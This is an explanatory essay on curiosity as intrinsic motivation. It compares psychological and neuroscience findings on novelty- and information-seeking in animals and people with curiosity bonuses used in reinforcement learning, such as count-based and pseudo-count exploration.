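# Curiosity and intrinsic motivation in brains and in AI, and why curiosity may transfer more easily than other human drives

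## What curiosity is and what carrying it into a machine would mean

Curiosity is the drive to find things out even when no outside reward depends on it. A child who turns over a stone to see what lives underneath is curious, and so is a rat that inspects fresh bedding before it touches its food. Psychologists treat curiosity as a form of intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for the satisfaction of the activity itself. Since the early 1990s, machine learning researchers have built a counterpart into artificial agents, a reward signal that increases when the agent meets something new or surprising, or when it learns. One practical reason is that an agent rewarded only for finishing a task may never finish it even once, which leaves it with no reward to learn from.

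If engineers copy more of how the brain learns, AI systems might also acquire some human motives. Curiosity looks like the easiest one to transfer, but whether it is depends a good deal on how curiosity is defined.

### Berlyne's account

Most later work on curiosity starts from that of Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist at the University of Toronto. According to the standard theories of the 1930s and 1940s, animals act to eat, reproduce and avoid injury, and learn everything else to serve those ends. Exploration did not fit these theories well. Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish translation of a 1966 article in *Science*, pointed out that a hungry rat may inspect something new before it eats, and that birds approach strange objects at some risk to their lives. Exploration also begins so soon after birth that hunger or fear of pain can hardly explain it.

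Berlyne defined curiosity narrowly, as the discomfort that comes from lacking information. This discomfort leads to specific exploration, a search for the particular facts that would end it. In one early test, people could press a key to replace a blurred picture. A sharp version of the same picture seemed to work better as a reward than a sharp picture of something else. These preliminary results fit Berlyne's definition, since only the sharp version of the same picture provides the missing information.

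Animals also look for stimulation when they have no particular question to settle. Monkeys in a closed box will work for up to 19 hours straight to open a door and see into the next room. Berlyne called this diversive exploration, the search for a comfortable amount of novelty and change from any source, and thought it had little to do with curiosity proper. Later writers have mostly counted it as curiosity. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, describe specific and diversive curiosity as two ends of one dimension. Their other dimension, also Berlyne's, runs from perceptual curiosity, which looking or sniffing can satisfy, to epistemic curiosity, which requires knowledge that a person can store and reason from.

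Berlyne studied epistemic curiosity using literary quotations. Each came with two or three possible authors and the number of schoolteachers, out of a hundred, who had supposedly picked each one. People were more curious when there were three candidates instead of two, and when the votes were more evenly split. Both conditions increase uncertainty as information theory defines it, which is −Σ p log₂ p bits for possibilities with probabilities p. A 90–10 split between two authors gives about 0.47 bits, a 50–50 split gives 1 bit, and an even three-way split gives about 1.58 bits.

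Novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity all depend on a comparison, either between two things or between a thing and what someone expected. Berlyne called them "collative" properties because to collate is to compare. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016) acknowledge in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* that psychologists still have no agreed definition of curiosity, but credit the collative idea with giving later modellers something they could express mathematically.

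The account is weakest where it treats curiosity as a discomfort. Rats that are neither hungry nor thirsty will cross an electrified floor to reach a new area, an old finding that the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) uses against such theories in *Natural curiosity*. Nothing had puzzled the rats beforehand, and Nagel concludes that curiosity is closer to an appetite for surprise than to an itch. This matters for building a machine, because an agent penalized for uncertainty can avoid the penalty by staying away from everything unfamiliar, while an agent rewarded for surprise has to seek it out.

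Animals also become less curious in some conditions. When Berlyne happened to house some rats next to noisy machinery, they pressed a bar more often for a familiar light or buzzer than for a new one, while rats from a quiet room did the opposite. Pain and fear likewise make people less willing to seek novelty or complexity. In a machine, a reward for novelty alone does not weaken in such conditions unless a designer makes it do so.

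### Novelty, surprise, uncertainty and control

Both everyday speech and some of the science use "curiosity" for several different things. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, complain that many studies use "novelty" and "surprise" interchangeably, although detecting novelty requires checking against memory and detecting surprise requires comparing with an expectation.

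Novelty is different from surprise. Suppose someone comes home to find the fridge missing because a flatmate has sent it for repair. They are surprised because they expected it to be there. If the flatmate had mentioned the repair that morning, the kitchen would still be novel, because the person had never seen it without the fridge, but it would not be surprising. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and expresses both concepts as formulas. The novelty of a situation is −log p, where p is roughly the share of past experience that the situation has taken up, so novelty falls with repeated visits. Surprise is greater when the person had assigned a lower probability to what happened next, given what they had just done.

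Uncertainty means not yet having the answer. Nagel gives the example of a sealed envelope that someone has promised not to open. After three days on the hall table, the envelope is neither novel nor surprising, but the person's curiosity about its contents keeps growing.

The wish for control is also distinct from curiosity. A toddler who flicks a light switch on and off twenty times knows what the light will do, and the fun seems to lie in making it happen. The psychologist Robert White named this motive "effectance" in 1959, and *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* lists motives tied to the ability to change the world through action as one of the three main classes of intrinsic motivation. The wish for control often accompanies curiosity, since acting on things is a good way to learn about them, but a person can want control over something even when they have nothing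 left to learn about it.

### Reinforcement learning and the exploration problem

The machine counterpart of motivation comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more of a numerical reward. For example, a robot might have to find a screwdriver in a kitchen full of drawers. The agent is the program that controls the robot. The state is the situation as the program represents it, such as the position of the arm and which drawers are open. An action is a move, such as pulling a handle. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, which might be 1 when the gripper closes on the screwdriver and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training adjusts that rule.

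Pulling a handle brings no reward by itself, so the agent needs to connect it with a reward that comes later. It does this by learning values, which are estimates of the total reward that tends to follow an action. When the gripper closes on the screwdriver, the estimates for the steps that led there also go up. The reward prediction error, which is the difference between the expected and received reward, drives these changes. Many dopamine neurons in the brain also signal this error.

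Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the agent's own actions. Its mistakes are prediction errors about events, not rewards. For example, if the model predicts that a drawer holds cutlery and the agent finds string, that is a prediction error even though the agent correctly expected zero reward.

Any such agent has to divide its time between exploiting what has worked and exploring what might work better. If it only exploits, it can get stuck with the first passable option it finds. The simplest remedy is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one on a small fraction of steps. This works fine when rewards are dense, meaning they arrive often enough to show whether the agent is making progress.

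Learning from reward breaks down when rewards are sparse. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* splits the agent's job into finding a sequence of actions that leads to reward, and then remembering that sequence and generalising from it. Finding the sequence is the exploration problem, and the agent has nothing to remember until it has solved that. Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game, became the standard test because a player must do many things right before scoring any points.

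In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, twelve people clicked through pictures, looking for a goal picture, with four buttons under each one. At each of the seven pictures along the route, one button led onward, one did nothing, and two led to a group of trap pictures whose only exit led back to the start. Random clicking gets past any one picture about a third of the time, and past all seven in a row about once in 2,200 attempts. Reaching the goal this way takes about 10,000 clicks on average, while the participants needed 118, with no sign of progress along the way.

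Novelty-seeking explained people's choices better than seeking surprise or uncertainty. But the layout favoured novelty-seeking. People kept landing in the traps, so the pictures they had seen least were the ones nearest the goal. Seeking novelty would have helped them less in a maze with interesting dead ends.

Rewards can also be deceptive. Uber's researchers, writing about the same Atari game, rank this as an even harder problem. If the kitchen robot gets a small penalty for bumping into furniture, it may learn to keep its arm still long before it touches the screwdriver.

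The usual answer is to add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience or knowledge, to the extrinsic reward for the task. The robot then gets a small reward for opening a drawer it has never opened, whether or not there is a screwdriver inside. Learning does not strictly require an intrinsic reward. Nagel's counterexample is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play world-beating chess from the rules and a reward based on wins, draws and losses, without being designed to seek knowledge. She argues that curiosity speeds up learning, most of all where extrinsic rewards are rare.

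### A bonus, a drive and a means to an end

Suppose the robot pulls open a drawer that it has never opened. At least three explanations fit, and people call all of them curiosity.

The robot may be in training with a curiosity bonus, an intrinsic reward that its designers add to the task reward. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* describes experiments in which the agent's training signal combined the game score with a curiosity bonus based on how badly the agent predicted what came next. The bonus is part of the training procedure, so nothing needs to compute it once training stops.

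The robot may instead have a curiosity drive, a standing motive to find things out for their own sake that is active while the robot runs. Such a robot is drawn to the unopened drawer regardless of what happened in training.

Or the robot may need the screwdriver. Opening drawers is then instrumental information-seeking, meaning the robot gathers information because it helps with something else. It would skip the drawer if it already knew what was inside.

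Seeing a robot open one drawer cannot settle which of these is at work, but changing the circumstances might. If the robot is told where the screwdriver is, a purely instrumental searcher will go straight to it. A robot with a curiosity drive still has a reason to look in the other drawers, and should move on from each as it becomes familiar. A robot that was trained with a bonus and has finished training is harder to classify, because a reward shapes the policy during training but the finished policy need not pursue what the reward measured. The robot might have picked up a real drive, a habit of pulling handles, or only a good knowledge of kitchens.

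The same ambiguity appears in living things. In an example from Scientific American's *How the Science of Curiosity Boosts Learning*, a child who asks why rainbows happen may have just seen one, or may have a science exam in the morning. A monkey that works for a glimpse of the next room may suspect that the view will be useful, and Kidd and Hayden doubt that an observer could tell. They settle for a rough definition of curiosity as a drive state for information, whatever the reason for it. That definition is reasonable for a young science of animal behaviour but too loose for AI, where it matters in practice whether an agent will stop looking once its task is done.

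Experimenters can partly separate curiosity from instrumental motives by making the information useless. In a study by Hsee and Ruan that Nagel recounts, people waiting in a room had trick pens to play with. Pens with red stickers gave a painful shock when clicked, those with green stickers didn't, and those with yellow stickers could do either. In four minutes, people clicked an average of about four yellow pens, fewer than two green and about one red. An instrumental motive doesn't easily explain this, because they had nothing to gain from knowing which yellow pens gave shocks, and finding out sometimes hurt.

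### A partly brain-inspired AI

A partly brain-inspired AI would use the brain's methods of learning, but its designers would choose the reward signals. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes develops this idea in an online series on brain-like AI. In one part, *Two subsystems*, Byrnes (2026) argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the striatum, learns from scratch, meaning that it starts life producing useless output and improves with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has largely built-in circuits, and one of its jobs is to send reward signals to the part that learns. On this view, a squirrel's cortex and a person's run broadly similar learning algorithms. Squirrels and people behave differently partly because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human one rewards, say, social status. This division is Byrnes's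 reading of the anatomy, though others have proposed similar ones.

An engineer who copied only the learning part would still have to write the rewards, and could choose any, even one that no animal has, such as a reward for a rising bank balance. Carrying a human drive into such a machine therefore means writing a reward signal that does the same job as the brain's own. It is not enough for the machine to understand the drive or have it as a goal. Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, which people form from their drives and everything they have learned.

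The claim to test is that curiosity would transfer to a machine more easily than other human drives, such as hunger, fear, affection or the wish for status. This claim has two parts, either of which could be true without the other. Curiosity might be easier to write down as a reward signal, and it might also be more likely to last as a motive in the finished agent. Byrnes lists a curiosity drive, with a question mark, among the things general intelligence needs. He also thinks designers could probably turn it off once the agent knew enough about the world.

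## How brains signal novelty and reward information

The best-studied candidate for a curiosity signal involves dopamine, a chemical that midbrain neurons release in many parts of the brain, especially the striatum, which helps select actions. Neuroscientists have long linked dopamine to rewards such as food and water. Some dopamine neurons also respond to new things and to the prospect of learning something, and researchers disagree about what those responses are for.

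### The reward prediction error

According to the standard account, which Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague set out in 1997, dopamine neurons signal the reward prediction error, δ = R − Q, where R is the reward an animal receives and Q is the reward it expected. The neurons fire a burst when the reward is better than expected, barely change their firing when it is as expected, and briefly go quiet when it is worse. After each trial, the estimate moves a little towards the reward received, so the new Q is the old Q plus αδ, where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If a monkey expects two drops of juice and gets four, δ is 2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the new estimate is 2.2 drops.

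As the animal learns, the burst comes earlier. Once a monkey knows that a certain picture is followed by juice, the juice is no longer a surprise and the neurons hardly respond to it. They respond to the picture instead, as long as the monkey could not predict when it would appear.

If this account is right, the neurons should respond the same way to two options that lead to the same amount of water on average, because neither is better news than the other.

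### Monkeys that choose to know early

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let two rhesus macaques choose whether to find out early how much water they would get. On each trial, the monkey picked one of two coloured targets by looking at it. One colour brought up a cue whose shape showed whether a big or small drink was coming, while the other brought up a cue with a random shape. The drink arrived a few seconds later, and was equally likely to be big or small whichever target the monkey had picked.

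Within a few days both monkeys strongly preferred the informative colour. One chose it about 80% of the time, and the other almost always did. Choosing it brought them no extra water and hardly affected how often they completed a trial.

The monkeys' preference for early information does not seem to come from being able to get their mouths ready for a big drink and so enjoy the water more. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka tested this by adding a second cue that always revealed the size of the drink well before the water came. The monkeys could then prepare on every trial, and their choice was only between knowing at once and knowing slightly later. They still preferred to know at once, about as strongly as before. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the two colours, both monkeys switched to the newly informative one, so they were not simply attached to a colour.

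The experimenters also recorded from 47 presumed dopamine neurons while the monkeys did the original task. They identified the neurons by their electrical signature and kept only those that responded to the value of water. The results are therefore weak evidence of how common the information response is among dopamine neurons in general.

In most respects the neurons fitted the standard account. They fired more when an informative cue signaled the big drink and less when it signaled the small one, then hardly reacted when the water came. After a random cue, they responded little to the cue and strongly to the water. The exception came earlier in the trial, when many of the neurons fired more if only the informative target was available and less if only the random one was, although both led to the same amount of water on average.

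This response also seemed to be stronger when the monkeys wanted the information more. The monkey with the stronger preference had the stronger neural response. In the other monkey, the response was stronger on days when it chose information more often (a correlation of 0.44), while the neurons' responses to water did not vary with that preference. The two results agree, but the first is weak evidence because it compares only two animals, and the correlation in the second is moderate.

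The neurons' responses would still fit the idea of a reward prediction error if the brain counted information as a reward and added its value to that of the water. Similarly, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest that dopamine reinforces seeking information just as it reinforces seeking water, so that the brain values both on a common scale. Engineers do much the same when they add an intrinsic reward to a task reward. However, the monkeys were finding out about their own next drink, and wanting to know that is much narrower than curiosity about the world.

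### Information or good news?

If the monkeys did not value information at all but enjoyed looking forward to a big drink, they would still choose the informative colour, because without it they could never be sure a big drink was coming. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka knew their experiment could not show why information was valuable to the monkeys, and they list anticipatory emotions among the possible reasons.

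*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (Iigaya, Story and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a model. It starts from savouring, the term in economics for the pleasure of waiting for something good, such as a holiday. In the model, this pleasure at any moment is R·e^(−νd), where R is the size of the coming reward, d is the time left to wait, and ν sets how steeply the pleasure rises as the reward gets near. The value of a cue is the value of the reward plus η times the total pleasure of the wait, with both discounted for delay.

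Savouring alone does not explain the monkeys' choices, because over many trials it comes to the same amount with or without advance information. An animal that knows what is coming savours a big drink half the time and a small one the other half, while an animal that does not know savours an average drink every time. Iigaya and colleagues therefore also assumed that surprise makes savouring stronger. They set the weight on savouring to η = η₀ + c|δ|, where η₀ is the ordinary weight, δ is the reward prediction error when the cue appears, and c sets how much that error increases the weight.

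In a simplified case, the big drink is worth 1, the small one is worth 0, and A is the pleasure of waiting for a certain reward of 1. A monkey that sees a random cue expects 0.5 and is not surprised, so its savouring is worth 0.5η₀A. A monkey that sees the good cue expects 1 and gets a surprise of 0.5, which raises the weight on savouring from η₀ to η₀ + 0.5c, so its savouring is worth (η₀ + 0.5c)A. The bad cue is equally surprising but leaves nothing to savour. Averaged over good and bad cues, the informative option is worth 0.5η₀A + 0.25cA. This is 0.25cA more than the random cue, even though the calculation includes no value for information itself.

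The model was partly a response to strange behaviour in pigeons. In one experiment, pigeons could choose a target that always led to food, or one that led to food only half the time but showed straight away whether food was coming. When the wait for food was long enough, they tended to prefer the second target, even though they missed half their meals. Some also pecked excitedly after the cue that food was coming, but much less after a similar cue when food was already certain. Shannon's measure of information doesn't easily explain why the wait matters, because a cue carries the same number of bits whether the food comes in two seconds or thirty. In the savouring model, a longer wait gives the birds more time to look forward to the food, until discounting outweighs the benefit. The model therefore predicts that with very long waits the birds will go back to the certain food, but nobody has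 seen this in animals, except possibly in one pigeon.

The model can also reproduce later recordings by Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka from the lateral habenula, a small region whose neurons respond to rewards in the opposite way to dopamine neurons. The neurons' response to a cue depended on how likely the monkey had been to get an informative one. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka interpreted this as a prediction error about information, but Iigaya and colleagues get the same pattern from savouring, so the recordings don't show which explanation is right.

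This difference affects how an engineer could copy the drive into a machine. If information is itself a reward, the engineer can add it to the machine's reward function as a separate term. If animals seek information because they savour good news, the drive depends on rewards they already have. A machine with a copy of that drive would seek news about its own rewards and might ignore other information.

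Some obvious tests do not separate the accounts very well. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024), a review of such experiments across species, reports that people and monkeys want information more when the outcome is more uncertain. The information account predicts this, but so does the simplified savouring model. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives with probability p. Good news comes with probability p and brings a surprise of 1 − p, so the advantage of knowing is proportional to p(1 − p). This peaks at p = 0.5, where the uncertainty in bits also peaks.

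The effect of a longer wait doesn't distinguish savouring from a dislike of not knowing either. In experiments by Iigaya and colleagues, people preferred early news more strongly when they had longer to wait. Savouring predicts this, but so does Berlyne's view that not knowing is unpleasant while it lasts, because early news would then spare people a longer period of discomfort.

Tests with bad news distinguish the accounts better. An animal that values information should want to know even when it can only learn that something bad is coming, whereas an animal that savours good news should have no such wish, and may prefer not to know if surprise also makes dread worse. According to Ajuwon and colleagues, pigeons do not work for cues that announce only bad outcomes, which fits the savouring account. Rats still choose the informative option when no obvious signal announces the good outcome,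 although they could perhaps infer from the absence of the bad signal that food is coming. Goldfish showed no preference for advance information, although many species, from fish to people, learn to associate cues with rewards. The experimenters took this as a hint that the species with the preference have evolved something beyond ordinary conditioning. Some results in rats and monkeys suggest that both mechanisms operate at once.

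### Curiosity that ends in regret

People also look up information that is almost sure to make them feel worse, which is hard to explain as a preference for good news. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues studied this with a balloon game in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (2026). Players lay in a brain scanner and chose how many times to pump a balloon, up to twelve. More pumps earned more points, but each balloon had a hidden, random limit and burst if the player exceeded it. After each round, players could find out the limit, though they usually had to wait a few extra seconds to see it.

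When a balloon survives, the player has already banked the points, and seeing the balloon's limit is likely to disappoint because it will almost always show that a few more pumps would have earned more. The 38 players analysed still asked to see the limit after about 52% of successful rounds, compared with 40% of rounds in which the balloon had burst. Afterwards they rated how their mood had changed on a scale from −10 to 10. The average was −0.42 when they had looked and 0.47 when they had not, and the more points they had missed, the worse they felt. An earlier study by FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama, which used nearly the same game, found the same.

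When players decided to look, scans showed more activity in the caudate, part of the striatum, and in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. Lau and colleagues connect this with the distinction between wanting something and liking it. A food cue can create an urge to eat that is out of proportion to the pleasure of eating, and the prospect of an answer may create a similar urge. In an earlier experiment by Lau's group, people accepted the risk of an electric shock to satisfy their curiosity or their hunger, and accepting the gamble was associated with caudate activity in both cases. However, the scanner measures blood oxygen, so these results cannot show that dopamine neurons were firing.

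The game is also an imperfect test of curiosity, because some of the looking may have been instrumental information-seeking, an unsuccessful attempt to play better. The limits were random, so one balloon's limit did not help predict the next, and Lau and colleagues treat the information as useless. But players could reasonably have hoped to learn how big the balloons usually got. They pumped about 5.1 times on average when the average limit was about 6.1, and they pumped more after seeing that they had missed a lot. They were also more likely to look when each pump was worth more points.

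Even so, a player who has banked the points has no good news left to savour. The balloon players, along with the people described earlier who clicked on pens that might shock them, make it unlikely that savouring explains all of human curiosity. They also show a drawback of curiosity. A brain or machine that is rewarded for any answer, good or bad, will sometimes seek answers that leave it worse off.

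### Novelty as a reason to explore

Dopamine neurons can also respond to a picture simply because the animal has never seen it. The standard account does not easily explain this, since an unfamiliar picture has not yet predicted any reward. In 2002 Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan proposed that the response acts as a bonus, making a new thing slightly rewarding in itself so that the animal approaches it and finds out whether it leads to other rewards. Many later models also add novelty to the reward prediction error.

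Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, give the novelty signal a different job. In their model it affects what the animal chooses now, and the reward prediction error alone affects what it learns. They work with the standard problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with different unknown payouts. A good strategy is to rank each machine by

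V = Q + θσ,

where Q is its average payout so far and σ is how uncertain that average still is. The weight θ sets how much the gambler favours uncertain machines. The term θσ is called an uncertainty bonus.

Suppose machine A has paid 10 on average over 16 plays, with an uncertainty of 1, and machine B has paid 9 on average over 4 plays, with an uncertainty of 2. With θ = 2, A scores 12 and B scores 13, so the gambler tries B. If B keeps paying 9 on average, four more plays reduce its uncertainty to about 1.4 and its score to about 11.8. This is below A's score of 12, so the gambler goes back to A.

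The model's main contribution is to explain how the brain might compute this bonus using two pathways through the striatum. One promotes an action, and its connections (G, for "go") grow stronger mostly when the action turns out better than expected. The other holds the action back, and its connections (N, for "no-go") grow stronger mostly when the action turns out worse than expected. An action that is usually well rewarded builds up more G than N, so half the difference between them gives the average reward, Q. An action whose reward varies a lot builds up both, so half their sum gives the spread of the rewards, S.

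Dopamine excites the "go" pathway and dampens the "no-go" pathway. In the model, this makes the total drive towards an action Q + λDS plus some noise, where S is the spread of the option's payouts, D is the amount of dopamine at the moment of choice and λ is a constant. More dopamine therefore strengthens the pull towards options whose payouts vary. The uncertainty σ about an option's average payout is S/√n after n plays, so a machine with highly variable payouts can still have a well-known average. To get σ from S, the brain needs a factor that shrinks as 1/√n. If the dopamine response to an option shrinks that way as the option becomes familiar, multiplying it by S gives the uncertainty bonus. Some machine learning bonuses for rarely visited states use the same 1/√n.

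Wang and colleagues checked this against existing recordings of 58 dopamine neurons in monkeys. The monkeys had watched new pictures, each followed by a drop of juice with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds after a picture appeared, the neurons' response did not depend on the chance of juice, but it got weaker each time the picture came back. Between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, once the monkeys had learned what the pictures predicted, the response depended on the chance of juice, as a reward prediction error should. The same neurons may therefore signal novelty first and reward just after.

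The early response fell somewhat faster than the ideal, shrinking roughly as n to the power −0.79 rather than −0.5, where n is the number of viewings. By the fourth viewing, the part of the response that fades had dropped to about a third of its first value, compared with half in the ideal case. Some of the response never faded, which in the model leaves a lasting preference for options with variable payouts, even when there is nothing more to learn about them. In simulations, the faster decline made little difference to how well the strategy did. It mattered more whether learning slowed down as options became familiar. The brain-based strategy did better overall than several standard algorithms when learning slowed, but worse than some of them when it didn't.

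Wang and colleagues also fitted the model to people's choices in a game with two slot machines. People seemed to favour the machine they were less certain about, and to choose more randomly when they were less certain overall. The model produces both effects because its dopamine response is stronger and more variable for new pictures. It described the choices about as well as a more abstract model that doesn't represent the brain, and somewhat better by a measure that penalises extra parameters less.

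The weak point is that no single experiment connects the neural and behavioral evidence. The neurons were recorded in monkeys that mostly watched pictures without choosing, and the studies of choice tested people without measuring their dopamine. The model also requires a separate novelty signal for each option, although a single dopamine neuron can reach thousands of neurons in the striatum. It predicts that people with a gene variant associated with more dopamine transmission in the striatum will be more drawn to uncertain options, but at least one study found that they were less drawn to them. Wang and colleagues suggest a direct test. A burst of dopamine within 0.2 seconds of the options appearing should make an animal explore more on that same choice, before it can learn anything.

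In this model, novelty also matters only where rewards are uncertain. When an option always gives the same reward, S is zero and so is the bonus, however new the option is. The model therefore describes a good way to find rewards, but it does not explain why an animal would look at something new that has no bearing on reward.

In *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli*, Kutlu, Cajigas Gabriel and colleagues (2025) studied novelty in a setting with no rewards in the usual sense. They measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, another part of the striatum, in mice that had learned that a tone signals a foot shock. When an unexpected light came on with the tone, dopamine release increased, although the light changed nothing about the shock. A light or tone in the middle of a long series of shocks had a similar effect. Some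 of these changes outlasted the new event and altered the response to later tones and shocks, in some cases reversing the direction of the response to the tone.

In another part of the experiment, Kutlu and colleagues left out the shock on one trial in five, and dopamine rose on those trials too. They count this as novelty, but by the definitions in the previous section it is surprise. The standard account can explain it, since a missing shock is better than expected. The results with the light are better evidence, and suggest that dopamine in this region responds to novelty even when the new thing is irrelevant. However, the mice had no chance to seek the light out, so the experiment cannot show that they found it rewarding.

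### Novelty-seeking outside the dopamine system

Researchers have linked curiosity to norepinephrine as well as dopamine. Norepinephrine raises alertness, and the brain's main source of it is the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. Some researchers propose that dopamine drives curiosity about things that conflict with what a person already knows, while the locus coeruleus drives curiosity about things unrelated to that knowledge.

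Chen, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Age-Related Changes in Curiosity*, tested this idea on 68 young and 65 older adults. People looked at black-and-white photographs and rated how curious they were about the story behind each one. They then read the beginning of some of the stories, which the researchers had made either interesting or boring, and rated their curiosity again. The researchers used brain scans of 78 of the participants to estimate how intact the locus coeruleus was. People in whom it was more intact tended to stay closer to their first rating after reading.

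Chen and colleagues take the first rating as a measure of novelty-driven curiosity, which is doubtful. All the photographs were new to the participants, so novelty cannot explain why they were more curious about some than others. The link with the locus coeruleus was also weak, and the age groups do not fit it well. Older participants had a less intact locus coeruleus on average, yet they stuck more closely to their first ratings.

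The evidence is much stronger for the zona incerta, a thin layer of tissue below the thalamus, because experimenters have switched that region off and on. In *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2022) trained four monkeys to look at familiar patterns on a screen. When a monkey looked at a pattern, an object replaced it. Some patterns led to an object the monkey had never seen, and others led to a familiar one. The monkey got the same juice at the same time whatever it looked at, so the new objects were of no use to it. All four monkeys still moved their eyes faster to the patterns that led to something new, and the three that took a separate choice test preferred those patterns.

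Neurons in the zona incerta became more active just before the monkeys looked at a pattern that would turn into a new object. When the experimenters injected a drug that silenced this area on one side of the brain, the monkeys lost much of their preference for novelty on the opposite side of the screen but kept it on the same side. Tiredness or boredom is unlikely to explain this, because either would have slowed the monkeys on both sides. Weak electrical stimulation of the zona incerta instead sped up eye movements towards the opposite side, while stimulation of neighbouring areas did not.

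The dopamine neurons, by contrast, mostly did not respond to novelty. The experimenters recorded 32 of them, and 14 responded more to unexpected juice than to a cue that meant no juice. Only one fired more for novelty, and one fired less. The lateral habenula was not much more responsive to novelty. The experimenters then searched 17 other brain areas for neurons that predicted new objects, and found the largest share in part of the temporal lobe that handles vision and memory for objects. The signal appeared there earlier than in the zona incerta, where it was more closely tied to the coming eye movement. They propose that the temporal lobe recognises which patterns lead to something new, and the zona incerta turns that into an eye movement.

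This result differs from that of the 58 neurons Wang and colleagues analysed, possibly because the pictures in that experiment predicted juice and these objects did not. Ogasawara and colleagues accept that dopamine neurons respond to new objects whose reward value the monkey has yet to learn. Location may also explain the difference, since they recorded in the substantia nigra and the 58 neurons were in the neighbouring ventral tegmental area. In either case, some novelty-seeking appears to depend on a separate mechanism from reward learning. Someone designing an AI by copying only the brain's dopamine system might leave that mechanism out and have to build it separately. Judging by the monkey experiments, it would need to remember what the agent has seen and predict which action will reveal something new.

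Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues (2021) found in *A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior* that inhibitory neurons in the middle part of the zona incerta are essential when a mouse decides to investigate something. The team let the mice choose freely between two things because, as Ahmadlou explains in the talk *A brain circuit for curiosity*, a mouse makes much the same movements when it explores, eats and hunts, so an observer can learn its motive only from what it prefers. The decision to explore starts with a signal from the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain. The neurons in the zona incerta pass this signal on more or less strongly depending on how motivated the mouse is, and prompt close investigation by inhibiting the periaqueductal gray, in the brainstem.

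According to the review *Seeking motivation and reward*, switching this circuit on increased intense investigation in mice and switching it off reduced it, while more casual investigation did not change. Ajuwon and colleagues recount that when Ahmadlou's team stimulated the neurons with light, mice could come to prefer a new object to food. The stimulated mice also put more effort into investigating other mice, so the circuit does not seem to separate curiosity about objects from social interest. *Inhibitory medial zona incerta pathway drives exploratory behavior* (Sharma, Badenhorst and colleagues, 2024) describes another pathway out of this area, which runs to a part of the brainstem that controls walking and running.

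## Rewarding rarely visited states

The simplest way to make an agent curious is to count how often it has been in each state and reward it more for reaching states it has seldom visited. In *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, Strehl and Littman (2008) studied an agent that adds a bonus of β/√N to the estimated value of each action, where N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state and β scales the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after the agent has taken the action once, 0.5 after four times and 0.1 after a hundred.

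The bonus fades because the agent has less left to find out. It estimates what an action leads to by averaging over past tries, and its uncertainty about that average shrinks as 1/√N after N tries, as with the slot machines in the dopamine model. In effect, the bonus makes the agent value each action at about the best result still consistent with the evidence. Trying the action then either earns the expected reward or lowers the estimate.

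The bonus also affects choices made far from the unfamiliar state, because a rarely tried action raises the value of every step leading to it. A kitchen robot with this bonus would cross the room to reach a drawer it had never opened, whereas a robot that explores only through occasional random moves would reach the drawer only by chance.

Strehl and Littman proved that this works in small worlds, where the agent can list all the states and always knows which one it is in. With high probability, the agent acts almost as well as possible on all but a limited number of steps. Either its plan is close to the best one, or the plan will probably soon lead it to an action it has tried too few times. The second case can happen only a limited number of times, because each try brings the action closer to having been tried enough. The proof doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, since the agent may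 take a very long time to reach some part of its world. The limit on mistakes also grows roughly with the square of the number of states, so the guarantee is of little use when there are billions.

### Counting when no two images match

In the Atari game Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a busy road. The screen has 210 by 160 pixels, and the cars are rarely in exactly the same positions twice. If every distinct screen is a state, the visit count N is almost always zero. Almost all states therefore look equally new, and the bonus doesn't help the agent choose where to explore.

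Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, still obtained a useful count by using a density model, a program that learns from past images how probable any given image is. Such a model can generalise. After training on an image of the chicken on the far side of the road, it assigns a higher probability to the next such image, even if the cars have moved.

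The count comes from how much the model changes when it sees an image once more. Let ρ be the probability the model gives an image beforehand, and ρ′ the probability it gives the same image after training on it one more time. If the model were simply counting, and the image had come up N̂ times out of n̂, then

ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

The model supplies ρ and ρ′, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. Solving them gives the pseudo-count:

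N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

Any particular image is very improbable, so 1 − ρ′ is close to 1 and the formula is approximately 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1). If one more sighting doubles the image's probability, the pseudo-count is about 1. If it raises the probability by 10%, the pseudo-count is about 10, and if by only 1%, about 100. An image therefore counts as more familiar when the model has less left to learn about it.

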